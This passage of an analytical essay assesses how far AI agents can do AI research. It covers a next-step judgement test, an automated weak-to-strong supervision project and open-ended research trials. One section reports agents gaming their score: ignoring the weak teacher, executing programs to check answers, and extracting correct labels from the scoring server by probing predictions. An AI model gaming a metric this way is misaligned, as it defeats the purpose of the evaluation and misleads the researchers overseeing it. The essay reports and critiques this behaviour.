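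An overall comparison depends on how often researchers take detours. If a model won 64% of the time on detours and 20% of the time on other decisions, it would win more than half overall only if over two-thirds of decisions were detours. If a fifth were detours, it would win about 29% overall. These estimates are rough because the 20% isn't specific to Mythos Preview and many ordinary decisions are neither clear detours nor clearly strong choices.

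The judge's hindsight probably distorts both results, in opposite directions. Suppose most crashes of a certain kind come from faulty memory. A researcher checks the memory first and loses three hours, because this time the cause was an obscure setting. The judge will prefer a model that suggested looking at the settings, even though checking the memory was the better choice at the time. In the 127 moments where the researcher's choice worked out, the same hindsight counts against the model. The judge also can't know where the model's step would have led, since nobody carried it out.

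The 20% does help with another worry, that a Claude judge might favour suggestions from Claude models. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same 129 moments. That difference of about 17 moments is more than chance would usually produce, but it is still small.

In every session, a person had already decided what to investigate. Anthropic considers the test relevant because day-to-day research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next. The invented paper on rereading partly supports this, since the researcher's control experiment was a next step. One could stop that session when the agent reports 70% and see how many models propose a control, but this would not show whether any of them would have thought to ask about rereading.

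### Nine agents and a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents designed all their own experiments. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. Researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The score was the "performance gap recovered":

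(result − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score).

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and a new method reaches 75%, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

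The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. They were tuning known methods rather than trying to invent one, and at eight hours a day they would have had only about 112 hours between them. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the test data.

Humans chose the problem, the models, the data and the score, and supplied working code for the older methods. They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers, which would be a little under 69%. If so, the vague directions added nearly 30 percentage points. In earlier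 trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse, partly because many of the ideas were of the same few kinds.

The agents' best method worked on other data too, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. A second method recovered 75% in maths but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the results by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 78% of the gap, so it seems nobody has tested the 97% method at that scale. They also suspect that they applied the idea too simply.

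### Research or optimisation?

The agents made many choices that would count as research judgement in a person. They formed hypotheses, ran small tests before large ones and dropped ideas that failed. But they didn't have to decide what would count as progress, because the researchers had already decided that by choosing the score.

The agents' attempts to cheat show how much depended on that choice. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. In coding, where the task was to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs to find out. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. All these tricks raised the score without teaching anyone how to supervise a stronger model. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of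 them, and people had to judge that they shouldn't count.

Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the industry's term for an intuitive sense of which ideas will work. This is plausible if testing each idea takes little time and compute. Suppose that one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works and she has time to test five. She has a 67% chance of at least one success. An agent whose ideas work only one time in 50 has a 64% chance if it can test 50. But somebody has to be able to tell which of the 50 worked. That is trivial with a good score, but without one the agent has no way to choose between its results. This is why Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations.

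### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to review the agents' work. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing power for experiments.

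The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

Both reviewers said that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early ones, but the agents abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets, some of which the agents had made up. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

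Both agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious. The reviewers listed these flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats to their claims when they should have changed the research. Both left more than half of their budget for running costs unspent.

The sample is very small, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Opus 4.8 is also newer than Opus 4.6, which did very well on weak-to-strong supervision, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the kind of task. But nine agents sharing their findings did have an advantage over one working alone.

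Newer models may do better, but *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tried in November 2026 met the standard it expects of employees. The models, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were given real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Those tasks tested more than judgement, so they don't show how much of the shortfall was due to poor choices.

### How many words does a plan take?

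A different approach is to look at what people already ask agents to do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than 60 tasks. (Economists use the O\*NET database to break American jobs down into tasks.) The table applies the phases to the invented paper on rereading.

| Phase | What it covers | In the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
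| Decide | What to work on, what to continue | The researcher asks whether rereading helps |
| Design | Research ideas and specifications | The researcher specifies the control |
| Build | Code and datasets | The agent writes 1,800 of 2,000 lines |
| Run | Training, tests, hardware | The agent runs 24 experiments |
| Analyse | Experiments and models | The agent calculates a gain, and the researcher doubts it |
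| Communicate | Findings and decisions | The agent writes 70% of the words |

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. It admits the ratings are subjective. It divided tasks that require taste more finely than other tasks because people disagree so much about them.

OpenAI sorted its agents' text into these six phases and found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the tokens. This does not show that people do nearly all the planning. Fortune (2026) came close to that inference when it reported that planning was a minimal share of "the work researchers hand off", which treats a share of text as a share of work.

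The inference is weak because planning takes few words for people too. If the researcher in the invented paper had written all 7,000 words and 2,000 lines of code herself, her question and her control would still have made up less than 1% of the text, so by OpenAI's measure she would have done almost no planning.

The fraction can also fall while agents plan more. If their planning grows from one million tokens to three million while their total output grows from 100 million to 600 million, the planning share halves. Phases other than planning also need judgement. The researcher's refusal to trust the 70%, for example, would probably count as analysis.

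A more useful measure would compare agents' planning with people's on the same projects, or record who proposed each option and who chose between them. Even OpenAI's direct statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence than the token count.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a Chinese team's report on training a language model of the same name, uses human ratings instead of token counts. Nine core contributors rated how autonomously AI agents had handled each kind of work. They gave higher ratings to experimentation, monitoring and deployment than to designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgement.

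For example, the team compared several ways for the model to attend to earlier text. One design made slightly fewer errors than the others and another ran fastest, and the team chose the fastest. Agents can run such a comparison, but the numbers alone don't determine how much accuracy to give up for speed. The ratings are still only nine people's opinions of their own project. A low rating could mean that agents were bad at design or that nobody had let them try.

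### Does the choice of problem matter most?

Whether these limits make AI a mere assistant is in dispute. One side argues as follows:

1. Choosing what to work on is the part of research that matters most.
2. People still make that choice.
3. AI is therefore only a capable assistant, however much of the other work it does.

Anthropic considers this a natural objection to its own account of AI's progress, and gives roughly this argument in reply:

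1. Most progress in AI is incremental. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
2. AI is already very good at that kind of work.
3. Automating it therefore drives progress, even if AI never acquires good taste.

The first argument fails even if both its premises are true, because finding the decisive step in the answer is a substantive contribution, as is choosing the question. People posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before OpenAI's agents worked on it, but it would be absurd to call the proof routine assistance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* makes the more defensible claim that a predictive model working on a human-defined problem lacks scientific autonomy. A system can lack autonomy in that sense and still supply the decisive idea.

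Its second premise seems mostly true for now. But companies have mainly reported that people set priorities, which is weaker than showing that AI would set them badly.

Anthropic's argument is weakest where it infers that incremental work can be automated. In a cycle of scaling up and fixing what breaks, somebody has to decide what counts as broken and which of many possible fixes to try. Anthropic itself describes daily research as a chain of judgement calls when it explains why the next-step test matters. If that is right, an AI without good judgement can't take over all of the incremental work.

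Anthropic also puts direction-setting at a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and cites Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. But these are shares of effort, and the control experiment in the invented paper took an even smaller share, even though the result depended on it.

Anthropic's conclusion about speed doesn't depend on the stronger claim. If each researcher can steer far more work than before, research will go faster, within the limits of Amdahl's law. But that is a claim about uplift. The punch-card machines at Los Alamos also sped up research enormously by carrying out decisions that people had already made.

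Anthropic thinks taste may be just another capability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) instead describes "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It points out that most evaluations of AI research cover only verifiable tasks, so rapid progress on those evaluations may reveal little about open-ended work.

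Their evidence is the two rejected papers, from a study that all three worked on. It supports the existence of a gap, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. The three plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which should eventually show whether it is. Meanwhile, the rise in scores on the next-step test is some evidence that judgement is improving too, at least for small decisions.

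The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues may come from the same study. Each agent ran an AI reviewer on its own drafts, and that reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the experts' objections. A more lenient outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. If AI can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal, which would make open-ended work more like verifiable work. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one. The weak-to-strong agents also showed the risk of training a system against an imperfect score.

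Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving well-specified scores. That split matters more to the dispute than any of the percentages. If most of the work is improving scores, agents like those in the weak-to-strong project could already do much of what advances AI, once people have chosen the scores. A company could investigate by listing the changes that most improved its latest model and tracing who proposed each one, who decided to pursue it and whether a score already existed.
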